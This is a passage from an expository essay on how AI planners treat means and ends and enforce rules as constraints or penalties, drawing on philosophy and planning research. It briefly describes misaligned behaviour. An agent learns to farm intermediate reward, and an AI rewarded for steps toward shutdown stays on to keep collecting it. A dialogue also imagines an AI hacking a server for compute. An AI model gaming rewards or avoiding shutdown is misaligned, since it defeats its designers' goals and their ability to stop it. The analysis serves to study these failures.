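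Their example has three states, which the agent can visit again and again:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the instrumental goal.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of -1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

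The agent tries to get the highest average reward per step. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. A full round takes 17 steps on average, with 15 in the common state and one in each of the others. The total reward for a round is 20 - 1 = 19, which averages about 1.12 per step. The worst the agent can do is stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns -1 per step.

The instrumental goal nevertheless has a high value, because an agent that starts there skips an average of 15 steps in the common state. If the common state's value is 0, the instrumental goal's is 15 × 19/17, or about 16.76, and the terminal goal's is about 18.88. Mixing these values into the rewards gives the following results.

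| Share of value (β) | Mixed reward at the instrumental goal | Mixed average from going round | What the agent does | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | -1 | 1.12 | Goes round | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.22 | Goes round | 1.12 |
| 15% | 1.66 | 1.26 | Stays at the instrumental goal | -1 |

At a share of about 12.6%, the agent switches straight from the best possible behaviour to the worst. Larger rewards and longer waits lower this threshold. If M is 1,000 and leaving the common state takes 1,000 steps on average, a share of about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed share does the same harm if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

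This result requires repetition. On the errand, the agent receives only the worth of the state where it ends. If a designer replaces the worth w of each state with (1 - β)w + βV, ending at the pharmacy earns less than 8 for any β below 1. The agent can get the full 8 by continuing, so it still does better to continue.

This reassurance holds only if the values are up to date. If someone rules out the break-in but the designer still uses the old table, staying home has a value of 7, because the table assumes the agent can still get the medicine from there. Once β exceeds one-seventh, the agent prefers staying home to the clinic trip.

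### How the mixture arises

Designers sometimes reward means deliberately, because an agent learns faster from frequent rewards than from a single reward at the end. A system can also learn to reward means by accident when it infers a reward function from people's choices. A common method asks a person to choose between two short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also care about the situation at the end of a clip. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for their health, and an assistant that doesn't account for this will conclude that they enjoy vegetables.

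Marklund and colleagues consider two clips that each show a single step from the same starting state, one ending in state x and the other in state y. In their model of human choice, the probability that the person picks the first clip depends on V(x) - V(y). The system assumes it depends on r̂(x) - r̂(y) instead. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two differences equal. If the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward is then the value function plus a constant, so the system treats means entirely as ends. In the three-state example with ε at 1/15, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is more than about 1.08. Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so the system learns a mixture of reward and value.

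An environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily return to states that have high value and below-average reward. Marklund and colleagues see this pattern in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 experiment, an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues cite a video that shows a high learned reward as the agent moves up the ladder.

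They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment might begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer. If the AI receives reward for each short success and none after the patient is cured and leaves, it may keep repeating the one-minute exercise. Similarly, an AI rewarded for steps toward shutting down might stay on to keep collecting the reward.

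The theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, and the therapist and shutdown cases are thought experiments. Marklund and colleagues say that a real learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and leave a more general theorem to later work. Their account of how the mixture arises also assumes that people judge states by the values an ideal agent would assign. The proof that this mistake can be severe is therefore much stronger than the evidence that real systems make it.

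In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell also showed how to reward intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, the agent receives a bonus when it moves to a more promising state and a penalty when it moves to a less promising one. Staying at the instrumental goal earns no bonus, and the bonuses and penalties cancel out when the agent returns to where it started.

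### Do reasons pass from ends to means?

Philosophers similarly ask whether someone who has a reason to pursue an end also has a reason to take the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and notes that some philosophers have taken it to be the whole of practical rationality.

If merely having an end gave a person a reason to take the means, someone could acquire a reason to buy a crowbar just by deciding to rob a pharmacy. Simon Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* discusses this difficulty, called the *bootstrapping problem*. But if reasons come only from ends that people should have, it's hard to explain what a burglar does well when he plans a robbery cleverly.

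In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, John Broome holds that rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary to it, you intend the means. The burglar can satisfy this requirement by intending to get the crowbar or by giving up the robbery. Rippon defends a principle of this *wide-scope* kind, which applies to the combination of end and means and doesn't require the burglar to get the crowbar.

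Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that there is a separate, instrumental form of rationality. In a reply to critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, he says that having a goal neither is a reason nor provides one. He accepts that there are instrumental reasons but says they derive from other reasons. On this view, the reason to fetch the medicine in the errand example would come from the neighbour's need, and the agent's decision to make it a goal would add no further reason. Yudkowsky made the related point in his 2001 message that showing X is a means to Y doesn't show that everyone must do X, because Y may not be desirable.

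According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Niko Kolodny and Broome explored broader doubts about whether we have reason to be coherent at all, and Raz's objections were special cases of those doubts. The paper counts Benjamin Kiesewetter among the philosophers who follow Raz.

Someone can doubt that coherence matters for its own sake and still think that a reason to pursue an end gives you a reason to take the means to it. Kolodny and Kiesewetter both defend principles of this kind. Kolodny's principle applies to any means that might help, and the inherited reason is stronger when the means is more likely to work, much as event E inherited 83% of A's desirability. Under Kiesewetter's principle, if you ought overall to do something, you also ought overall to take any necessary means to it.

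Some philosophers object to Kiesewetter's principle because people don't always finish what they start. If the agent would stop at the clinic, going there would lose it 2 and gain it nothing, so perhaps it shouldn't go, even though it ought to bring back the remedy. Kiesewetter rejects the objection's assumption that what you ought to do now depends in this way on what you would actually do later.

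### When the means are impermissible

The break-in is a harder test. The agent has a reason to get the medicine to its neighbour, and breaking in would achieve that. Either this gives the agent a reason to break in, which stronger reasons outweigh, or it gives the agent no reason to break in.

The first view makes better sense of comparisons between forbidden actions. Breaking into the pharmacy and breaking into the bakery next door are both impermissible, but only the pharmacy break-in would help the neighbour. It seems natural to say that this counts in favour of the pharmacy break-in, though not enough to make it permissible.

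However, weighing reasons fits poorly with a rule that applies no matter what an action would achieve. In the errand example, a reason against the break-in worth more than 6 makes the clinic trip better. If the medicine were worth 100, that reason would have to be worth more than 96. A strict prohibition would have to outweigh any possible benefit, or work in some way that doesn't involve weighing.

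Weighing reasons separately for each action also causes trouble earlier in the plan. Suppose the reasons against breaking in are worth 50, clearly outweighing the reasons for it. Going to the pharmacy breaks no rule. If the trip is credited with the reasons for the break-in but not the reasons against it, it appears to be worth 7, compared with 1 for the clinic. The agent then sets out to do something it has already decided against. To avoid this, the agent must carry the opposing reasons backward along with the supporting ones. Breaking in then has a value of 9 - 1 - 50 = -42 from the pharmacy, so stopping there is better and the trip is worth -1.

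On the second view, the break-in inherits no reason, so the trip inherits none from it. The agent chooses the clinic without having to decide how much the prohibition weighs. This makes the second view simpler for a planner, but it doesn't capture the difference between the pharmacy and the bakery. The first view seems more accurate about reasons, as long as a defeated reason doesn't still support the steps leading to the forbidden action.

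Kiesewetter's principle avoids part of this dispute because it concerns what the agent ought to do overall. If the agent ought to deliver the medicine, and breaking in is the only way, then it ought to break in. But the agent ought not to break in, so it can't be true that the agent ought to deliver the medicine. The neighbour's need can still be a reason to help, and it supports whatever permissible means are available. For now that is the clinic trip, but if the night hatch opens, the agent will have a good reason to go to the pharmacy.

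## How rules of permissibility enter a plan

A designer can add the ban on break-ins to a planner in two ways. A *side constraint* removes break-ins from the agent's options, whatever they would achieve. A *penalty* leaves them available but subtracts a fixed amount from the value of any plan that includes one.

The term "side constraint" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book opens with the claim that individuals have rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls "famously bold." Pomona College's lecture notes *Nozick on rights* contrast his view with utilitarianism. A utilitarian who must choose between losing one life and losing ten will choose to lose one. Nozick observed that people don't usually calculate the effects of respecting a right before deciding whether to do so. They treat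 rights as limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, not as goals to achieve as fully as possible.

The difference matters when breaking a rule once would prevent more violations later. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* discusses a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. On Nozick's view, the sheriff must not kill and has no duty to stop others from killing, so his duties don't conflict. If the rule's purpose were to minimise innocent deaths, his refusal would be irrational.

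Suppose a fault will make a planning agent steal from two shops tomorrow unless it steals a spare part today. If each theft carries a penalty of 10, stealing the part reduces the total penalty from 20 to 10. A side constraint rules out stealing the part, so the agent never weighs that theft against tomorrow's two.

Nozick justifies the constraints by pointing to people's capacity to shape their lives according to an overall plan, which Essential Scholars (2022) describes as the source of a meaningful life. Using someone as a means to other people's ends disregards this capacity. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson objects that Nozick moves from "to some extent" to "entirely". A large penalty for using someone also protects people to some extent, so Nozick needs a further argument for removing the option.

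### What a penalty has to outweigh

In the errand example, a penalty has to exceed the same thresholds as the opposing reasons in the previous section. It deters the break-in only if it is greater than W - 4, where W is the worth of the medicine, so it must exceed 6 when W is 10 and 96 when W is 100. The designer therefore has to know how much the agent might gain in order to set the penalty, whereas a side constraint works for any W.

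Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, compared the two methods in a simulated warehouse. A robot used A* to plan a patrol around the edge of a room, under a norm to avoid squares where people were standing. Jones and Wray made the norm a prohibition by changing the line of the algorithm that checks whether a move is legal, and a penalty by changing the line that adds up the cost.

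The robot went around people only if the penalty was above 4 in a layout with an easy detour, or above 8 in one with a long detour. A robot with a penalty of 5 would therefore go around people only when the detour was easy. Jones and Wray think this is reasonable for a courtesy, which people also drop when it becomes too inconvenient. It would be inappropriate for a rule against theft, which people are expected to follow even when it is inconvenient.

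### Risk and conflicting rules

Penalties have an advantage over removing actions when an action only might break a rule. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the remedy from the clinic belongs to another patient. A planner that removes every action that might take someone else's property must remove the clinic trip. With a penalty of 50 for theft, the risk lowers the value of the trip by only 0.05, and the agent still goes.

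D'Alessandro (2024) makes a similar point about safety in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Every action affects many later events, and some of those effects will involve expected harm. If safety required an AI system never to harm anyone in any way, the system might not be able to do anything.

A designer could instead allow actions whose risk of breaking the rule is below some limit, such as 1%. But an agent that takes ten independent actions, each with a 0.9% risk, has about an 8.6% chance of breaking the rule at least once. So the designer also needs a limit on the risk of the whole plan.

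Penalties also help when rules conflict. Prohibitions can't conflict with each other if doing nothing satisfies them all, but a duty to act can conflict with a prohibition. Suppose the agent has promised to deliver the medicine tonight, and the only way to get it is to break in. If both rules are side constraints, no plan is permissible. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 5 and breaking in carries a penalty of 50, the agent goes to the clinic and breaks its promise.

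In the harder warehouse layout, the route around people took 30 moves. With a limit of 29, the robot with the prohibition couldn't find a plan and didn't move. Jones and Wray then let it relax the norm just enough to finish. It planned again with permission to disturb one more person, and completed the patrol disturbing only one.

This remedy depends on which duty matters more. Jones and Wray assume that the patrol is critical and the courtesy is less important. If an agent relaxed every rule that blocked its task, it would break into the pharmacy whenever there was no other way to get the medicine.

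### Problems with setting a price

A robot can't measure the right penalty for disturbing a person the way it can measure the extra time it takes to cross a square with a barrel in it. Jones and Wray suggest that an agent without a good estimate of the penalty might treat the norm as a prohibition. They also tried correcting penalties that were too low. If a robot with a penalty of 4 or less planned to disturb someone and had moves to spare, it planned again with a penalty of 5.

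Setting an enormous penalty to be safe brings back the problem with risk. If the penalty for theft is a million, a 1-in-1,000 chance of theft lowers the value of the clinic trip by 1,000, and the agent stays home. An infinite penalty has a further problem. Emet (2010) points out in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that if one killing is infinitely bad, a million killings are no worse.

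High penalties can also make planning slower. In the easier layout, the robot avoided people with either a prohibition or a penalty of 9, but it needed 5,055 decision cycles with the prohibition and 5,915 with the penalty, because the prohibition left fewer routes to examine. In the harder layout, where the robot couldn't finish without disturbing someone, it needed 14,654 cycles with a penalty of 9, 3,913 when the prohibition was relaxed, and 1,448 with a penalty of 5.

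The designer also has to decide how to combine penalties. *Felix Lindner Publications* summarises a 2016 paper on robots that may have to enter people's personal space. The paper considers whether a robot should intrude on one person to avoid intruding on several, and proposes four ways to combine the penalties.

Perhaps the most serious problem with penalties is that the agent compares them with its own estimate of the gain. If it mistakenly values the medicine at 100, a penalty of 50 won't stop it from breaking in. A side constraint depends on the agent recognising a break-in, but it doesn't depend on how much the agent thinks the medicine is worth. Penalties therefore suit courtesies and small risks better than rules that should hold even when the agent thinks it has a very good reason to break them.

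### Can every constraint become a ranking of outcomes?

Some philosophers think the contrast between constraints and values is less deep than it looks. Emet describes a project, associated with Amartya Sen, John Broome and James Dreier, that restates every ethical theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. The ranking of outcomes includes whatever the theory treats as relevant, such as who broke a promise.

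A planner can compare plans first by how many violations they contain and only then by their value. The clinic trip has no violations and the break-in route has one, so the clinic trip ranks first even if the medicine is worth a million. No fixed penalty could guarantee this for every possible value of the medicine. But if the planner ranks plans by their probability of violation in the same way, it will accept any loss of value to avoid even the smallest risk of a violation.

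The ranking also can't be the same for everyone. Emet considers a rule that forbids John to kill one person even to prevent George from killing two, and forbids George to kill one person to prevent John from killing two. A single ranking that captures the rule has to satisfy both of these:

- John killing one is worse than George killing two.
- George killing one is worse than John killing two.

For either man, killing two people is also worse than killing one. The ranking therefore makes John killing one worse than itself: it is worse than George killing two, which is worse than George killing one, which is worse than John killing two, which is worse than John killing one.

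The usual solution is an *agent-relative* ranking, in which John's killings count as worse from John's point of view and George's count as worse from George's. Emet thinks this gets the reason for the rule wrong. He argues that a worse outcome deserves more disfavour, so John would have to think that his murdering someone deserves more disfavour than George's murdering the same person, which seems self-centred.

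Emet compares this with good deeds. If a stranger could help someone slightly better than you could, insisting on doing it yourself would make you a "glory-monger". He sees no good reason for people to give special weight to their own wrongdoing but not to their own good deeds. A better defence of the rule would refer to the victim, whose dignity or rights give them a claim against each person who might harm them.

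Defenders could reply that agent-relative value has no such connection with what deserves disfavour. Emet answers that it would then be hard to see how agent-relative value relates to ordinary value. He accepts, though, that some things deserve more concern from particular people. A child's suffering, for example, deserves more concern from the child's parent than from other people.

Emet's objection is persuasive as an account of why killing is wrong, but a designer can still use an agent-relative ranking. A planner can give a low value to "I stole the medicine" even if that isn't why theft is wrong. The harder problem is that the ranking may also have to depend on time. In the faulty-agent example, a ranking that counts all of the agent's thefts equally still favours one theft today over two tomorrow. To forbid today's theft, the ranking has to give extra weight to what the agent does now.

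### Three places to apply a rule

A designer can apply a rule to each action as the agent takes it, to the finished plan, or inside the search. Checking each action requires no access to the planner, so it is easy to add to an existing system. But the check comes after the agent has committed to a route, which can cause the failures described in the next section.

Checking the finished plan keeps the agent from setting out on a forbidden route. On the errand, the planner proposes the break-in route, it fails the check, and the planner proposes the clinic trip instead. Finding a permitted plan this way can take a long time if there are many forbidden ones. Suppose the agent can add any combination of ten pointless chores to its trip, each lowering the trip's value by 0.1. There are then 1,024 versions of the break-in route, all worth at least 6. A planner that proposes plans from highest value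 to lowest has to propose all of them before it reaches the clinic trip.

If the planner applies the rule inside the search, it discards all those versions at once. A forward planner leaves out the break-in when it lists the actions available at the pharmacy. A regression planner doesn't work back through the break-in from "medicine in hand". A planner that passes values backward leaves out the break-in when it takes the maximum over actions at the pharmacy. All three then choose the clinic trip if they count the weaker remedy as worth having.

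A system can apply rules of permissibility both when it chooses an action and before it carries the action out. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for AI agents with three main parts. One part works out which types of action are permissible, another chooses the most effective action within those limits, and a guard checks each action before the agent carries it out. Because the agent knows the limits when it chooses, it doesn't have to discover them by having the guard reject its actions.

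Their permissible types describe whole sequences of actions and states in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before, after or throughout something else. In their example of an AI therapist, a type might be "assess self-harm risk". People have reasons to respect a patient's privacy rather than to produce a particular string of words, so the system has to work out whether its next words belong to a permissible sequence. This is difficult when it can't be sure how the patient will respond.

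An adviser, such as a user or a committee of experts, can correct the system by saying that an action was impermissible, why it was, and what the system should have done instead. Jahn and colleagues argue that separating the rules from the pursuit of goals makes the rules easier for people to inspect and challenge. They report two proof-of-concept systems but leave a fuller test to future work.

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose a test for what they call an action plan, an instruction of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". They derive a factual statement from an ethical principle, and the plan is ethical only if that statement is true. A machine-learning system can help establish the facts, but it doesn't choose the principle. On the errand, a principle of acting only in ways that everyone could adopt might produce the statement that pharmacies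 would still stock medicine if everyone in need broke in, and a plan to break in would fail the test if that statement were false.

The designer must also decide whether to allow actions the rule doesn't mention. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue about future AI systems, one participant describes a constraint as a blacklist or whitelist of strategies. If a blacklist names only "break in through the door", the agent can still climb through the window. A whitelist that names only the clinic trip stops the agent from using the pharmacy's night hatch, even though buying the medicine there is permissible.

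The two participants discuss a system that can carry out a six-month research project but doesn't hack into a server to get more computing power. One thinks a planner with a constraint against this could be stable, but expects that giving an AI system the right constraints would be as hard as giving it the right goals. The other imagines a system that knows how to hack the server but never considers it because its training didn't teach it to plan that way. Such a system might behave well without a rule against hacking. Its good behaviour would depend on how far its planning extends to new situations, which the participants disagree about.

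### Rules about whole paths

A *path rule* permits or forbids a whole sequence of actions rather than a single action. Suppose a walker may cross one private garden but not two. The first half of the walk takes 1 minute through a garden or 3 by road, and the second half takes 1 minute through another garden or 4 by road.

| First half | Second half | Total cost | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | Garden | 2 | no |
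| Road | Garden | 4 | yes |
| Garden | Road | 5 | yes |
| Road | Road | 7 | yes |

The best permissible route has a cost of 4. But a forward planner that stores only the lowest-cost way to the midpoint keeps the garden, at a cost of 1, and discards the road. It then has to use the road for the second half, which brings the total to 5.

A backward planner that saves only the lowest-cost way onward from the midpoint will keep the second garden. When it checks the combined route, it has to use the road for the first half, for a total cost of 4. This answer is right only by luck. If the costs of the two halves were swapped, the forward planner would find the route that costs 4 and the backward planner would choose the one that costs 5.

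As with the agent that reached the clinic soaked, the state leaves out part of the past that matters later, so the designer has to split that state in two.

| State at the midpoint | Cheapest way there | Cheapest permissible way onward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walker has used a garden | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The walker hasn't used a garden | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A forward planner now keeps one route to each state, and a backward planner keeps one route onward from each state. Both find the route that costs 4, whether the lower-cost road is in the first or second half of the walk.

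The rule determines how much information the planner must store. For "cross at most one garden", it only has to store whether the walker has already crossed a garden, however many gardens there are. For "don't cross the same garden twice", it has to store which gardens the walker has crossed. With 20 gardens, each location could have up to 1,048,576 versions, one for each possible set of crossed gardens.

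The rule also affects when the planner can discard a path. A walker who has crossed two gardens can't undo it, so the planner can drop that path immediately. But if the rule is that walkers must return any ladder they borrow, the planner can't reject a path as soon as a walker borrows one. It has to wait until the path ends or returning the ladder becomes impossible.

A penalty can sometimes replace the record. If each garden costs an extra 2.5, the best permissible route costs 6.5, while using both gardens or neither costs 7. Any penalty between 2 and 3 works here. But if the road costs 3 in both halves, no fixed penalty per garden makes the walker prefer to use just one. The walker uses both gardens when the penalty is below 2 and neither when it is above 2, and all the routes tie at exactly 2.

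### From permissible actions to permissible plans

Lindner and colleagues' work on plans covers principles about harm as well as tests for bad actions and for the best final state. Their principles need more information than an ordinary planning problem contains. The designer gives each action and fact a number for its moral value, negative if it is bad. An action's value is independent of the value of its effects, so an action can be bad even if its effects are good.

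Under Lindner and colleagues' *do-no-harm* principle, the agent may not cause harm that it could have avoided by doing less. A plan fails their test if leaving out one or more of its actions would remove any harmful fact from the final state. If an action can no longer take place because an earlier one is missing, they skip it and continue.

A weaker principle forbids harm only as a means to the goal. The test for whether a harm is a means keeps the plan's actions but removes the harmful effect from one or more of them. If the plan then fails to reach the goal for at least one choice of those actions, the harm was a means, and otherwise it was a side effect.

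The test for whether an effect is a means has to consider combinations of its instances because several actions may produce the same effect. In one example, an agent turns on an electric light and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing the light from only one source leaves the object visible, so the test has to remove both to show that illuminating the room was a means. But removing every instance of an effect isn't always right. If the agent presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change the light's final state, but removing only one does.

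The *principle of double effect* allows some harmful side effects but not harm as a means. In the version that Lindner and colleagues use, a plan has to meet five conditions:

1. None of its actions is bad in itself.
2. At least one part of the goal is good.
3. No part of the goal is bad.
4. No harm in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The good in the final state outweighs the bad.

They test their principles on two well-known dilemmas. In the *trolley* case, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. The designer marks pushing as bad in itself and pulling the lever as neutral.

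| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad actions | permissible | impermissible | polynomial time |
| Best final state (utilitarian) | permissible | permissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | impermissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
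| No avoidable harm (Asimovian) | impermissible | impermissible | PSPACE-complete |

If the man on the side track survived, the five would still be safe, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge model, removing the man's death also puts him back on the bridge, and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means.

This result depends on how the designer describes the facts. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact for the man being dead on the track. If the designer used separate facts for "on the track" and "dead", removing only his death would leave him in the trolley's path, where he would still stop it. His death would then be a side effect, but pushing him would still be impermissible because the action is bad in itself.

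The errand has the same problem. Suppose the designer marks a broken window as harmful but doesn't mark breaking in as bad. If one action both breaks the window and gets the medicine, the agent still gets the medicine when the broken window is removed, so the damage is a side effect. If the agent first breaks the window and then climbs through it, removing the broken window blocks the next step, so the damage is a means. Whether the burglary passes therefore depends on how many actions the designer divides it into.

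The last principle in the table comes from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots from causing harm or allowing it through inaction. A plan is impermissible under this principle if it ends with any harm that another plan could have avoided. In both trolley cases, every choice, including doing nothing, leaves someone dead who could have lived, so an agent that may act only on permissible plans has none to choose from.

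The complexity results describe how hard it is to check a plan in the worst case. Looking for bad actions takes one pass through the plan. The *co-NP-complete* tests may require checking many combinations of actions to leave out, and a plan with 30 actions has about a billion of them, although a single combination is enough to show that a plan is impermissible. The *PSPACE-complete* tests are as hard as planning itself, because the checker has to know whether the agent could have reached a better state with a completely different plan.

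These results mean that checking a plan step by step for bad actions is much easier than checking it for harm in general. That is a practical reason to use simple prohibitions, even when they are cruder. Some checks are still quick. On the errand, for example, anyone can check all six paths by hand.

Most of these tests check only the state at the end of the plan, so an agent that hurts someone and then heals them can pass the do-no-harm test. To count the temporary injury, the designer has to give the model a fact that becomes true when the injury happens and stays true afterward. This is the same solution as recording whether the walker has used a garden.

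Some later work builds on these tests. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes how a program can explain its verdict by finding a necessary and sufficient reason, such as "lying is bad." Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, tried several ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle. A planner that generates such plans can avoid proposing and rejecting a long series of harmful ones.

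A permissible plan isn't always safe. D'Alessandro argues that an AI system could follow a plausible moral theory and still endanger people, while an abusive chatbot that talks only to a few researchers could be safe but immoral. When a catastrophe is possible, he would put safety first, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse human extinction. People should also doubt whether they have chosen the right moral rules and whether the system applies them correctly. On this view, a designer has a reason to keep safety limits even on plans that pass every moral test.

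### Limits on averages

Some rules limit how much of something an agent may do on average. A *Markov decision process* is a planning problem in which each action leads to different states with known probabilities and earns known rewards. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more costs that the agent has to keep within limits. With one cost, the problem is to choose a policy that achieves:

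max E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value and d is the limit. The cost could be energy, damage or the number of private gardens the agent crosses.

Suppose a coin toss each morning sends a walker either to the doctor or to the baker. Crossing a garden saves 4 units on the way to the doctor and 1 unit on the way to the baker. The walker may average at most one garden crossing every two days. The best policy is to cross the garden on the way to the doctor and take the road to the baker. The walker then crosses a garden on half of all days and saves an average of 2 units per day.

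Now suppose roadworks close the road to the baker, so the walker has to cross the garden to get there. Those trips use up the whole limit, so the walker has to take the road to the doctor. Nothing about the doctor trip itself has changed, but the right choice on it depends on what the walker would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

This conflicts with Bellman's principle that each part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. Before the roadworks, the best policy for the day was to cross the garden on the way to the doctor every time. But if the walker recalculates after the coin toss, with the same limit of half a garden, crossing for certain is no longer permissible, and the best the walker can do is cross with probability one half.

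Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) found this problem in processes that can settle into separate groups of states, with limits on how often certain states and actions occur. It can arise even when only one policy is optimal, so a planner can't avoid it by choosing another equally good policy.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) showed how to keep a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit at later states. In the walking example, the limit becomes one garden on doctor days and none on baker days, which still averages to half. After the roadworks, it becomes no gardens on doctor days and one on baker days. The planner can treat each trip separately, but it must first work out how to divide the limit between them.

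An average limit can also leave some people with little protection. Before the roadworks, every crossing goes through the garden near the doctor and none through the garden of the baker's neighbour. If the rule is meant to protect each owner, the designer should give each garden its own limit.

The limit can also apply to what actually happens. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) compares a limit on the expected average with one that the long-run average must meet with probability one. The two are equivalent in some problems but often allow different policies.

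For example, suppose the limit is one crossing every ten days. A walker tosses a coin once and, from then on, crosses every fifth day if it landed heads or never if it landed tails. The expected average is within the limit, but after heads the walker crosses twice as often as the rule allows. A limit on what actually happens rules out this policy. Haviv found that limits of this kind also avoid the conflict with Bellman's principle.

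A complete ban is simpler because its limit is zero. The number of break-ins can't be negative, so an average of zero means that the agent never breaks in, however any coin lands. The limit therefore stays zero in every later state, and the planner can leave the break-in out of its options everywhere. It can then search forward or pass values backward as before, if the rest of the problem meets the conditions for the two methods to agree.

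## Stopping too early when only impermissible means reach the goal

Once a planner excludes the break-in, no path in the errand leads to G, the state where the neighbour has the medicine. The clinic trip is still available and worth 1, but several reasonable-looking designs never take it. These designs *stop too early*, meaning they end the search or the action while a better permissible course is still available. An agent can do this by never leaving home, or by setting out on a route it can't permissibly finish.

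### Three designs that miss the clinic

A *goal-only planner* has the single goal that the neighbour gets the medicine, and its designer has removed the break-in from the available actions. The planner finds no plan, so the agent stays home and gets 0. Finding no plan is the correct answer to the problem the planner was given, but that problem doesn't include the weaker remedy.

A *veto design* separates planning from checking. The planner compares all six paths and submits S-P-M-G, worth 7. A checker rejects it because it includes a break-in. If the designer hasn't specified what happens after a rejection, the process ends and the agent gets 0, even though the planner had calculated that the clinic trip is worth 1.

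A *filtered agent* uses the value table computed without the rule, and a step filter enforces the rule. The agent goes to the pharmacy, where the filter blocks the break-in, and halts with -1.

| Design | What the agent does | Value | Loss compared with the clinic trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-only planner | Stays home | 0 | 1 |
| Veto design | Stays home | 0 | 1 |
| Filtered agent | Goes to the pharmacy and halts | -1 | 2 |

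None of these agents breaks in, so a test that counts only violations would give them the same perfect score as an agent that brings the remedy.

### Why the direction of search isn't the cause

The goal-only planner fails whichever way it searches. Forward search generates S, P, C and H, none of which satisfies the goal. Backward search goes from "neighbour has medicine" to "medicine in hand", finds no permissible action that achieves the second subgoal, and stops.

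Value propagation also works backward, but it finds the clinic trip if the designer removes the break-in first and counts the weaker remedy:

- V(H) = 4
- V(C) = max{0, 4 - 1} = 3
- V(P) = 0, because the agent can only halt there
- V(S) = max{0, 0 - 1, 3 - 2} = 1

M keeps its value of 9, since an agent that somehow had the medicine could still deliver it. But no permissible action leads from P to M, so that value isn't passed back to the pharmacy. A forward search over the permissible paths also gives a value of 1.

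### When stopping is right

If the weaker remedy is worth only 2, the clinic trip is worth -1 and the agent should stay home. The goal-only planner and the veto design both do, but only by luck. They would also stay home if the remedy were worth 9 and the clinic trip worth 6, because the goal-only planner ignores the remedy and the veto design still prefers the break-in route, worth 7.

The answer can change once the agent has set out. Suppose it has mistakenly gone to the clinic for a remedy worth 2. It should still bring the remedy back, because finishing leaves it with -1 and stopping with -2.

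### Dead ends and the price of failure

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld) defines a *dead end* as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. Which states are dead ends depends on both the goal and the rules. If only G counts as success and break-ins are allowed, the clinic is a dead end and the pharmacy isn't. If only G counts and break-ins are forbidden, home, the pharmacy and the clinic are all dead ends, so a goal-only planner can't tell them apart. If break-ins are forbidden but either remedy counts, only the pharmacy is a dead end.

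In the lecture slides *Deliberation with Probabilistic Domain Models*, Nau (2022) distinguishes explicit dead ends, where the agent can't act at all, from implicit ones, where it can keep acting but never reach the goal. Under the rule, the pharmacy is an explicit dead end. If the agent could walk around the building, the pharmacy would be an implicit one, and the agent might circle it forever.

Nau requires policies to be *closed*, meaning that they stop short of the goal only where no action is available. If the goal is either remedy, this requirement would prevent the agent from giving up at home, but it would also send the agent to fetch a remedy worth only 2.

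Kolobov and colleagues consider three situations. In the easiest, the agent can avoid every dead end and still be certain of reaching the goal, as in the errand when either remedy counts. A suitable search keeps raising its cost estimates for dead ends while its estimates for other states converge, so the plan avoids the dead ends.

In the second situation, the agent can't rule out failure but can put a finite price on it. Someone with an expensive concert ticket in another city could hire a business jet, or take a much cheaper flight and risk missing a connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight makes sense. If D is the price of failure, the lowest expected cost from state s is:

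J(s) = min{ D, min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)] }

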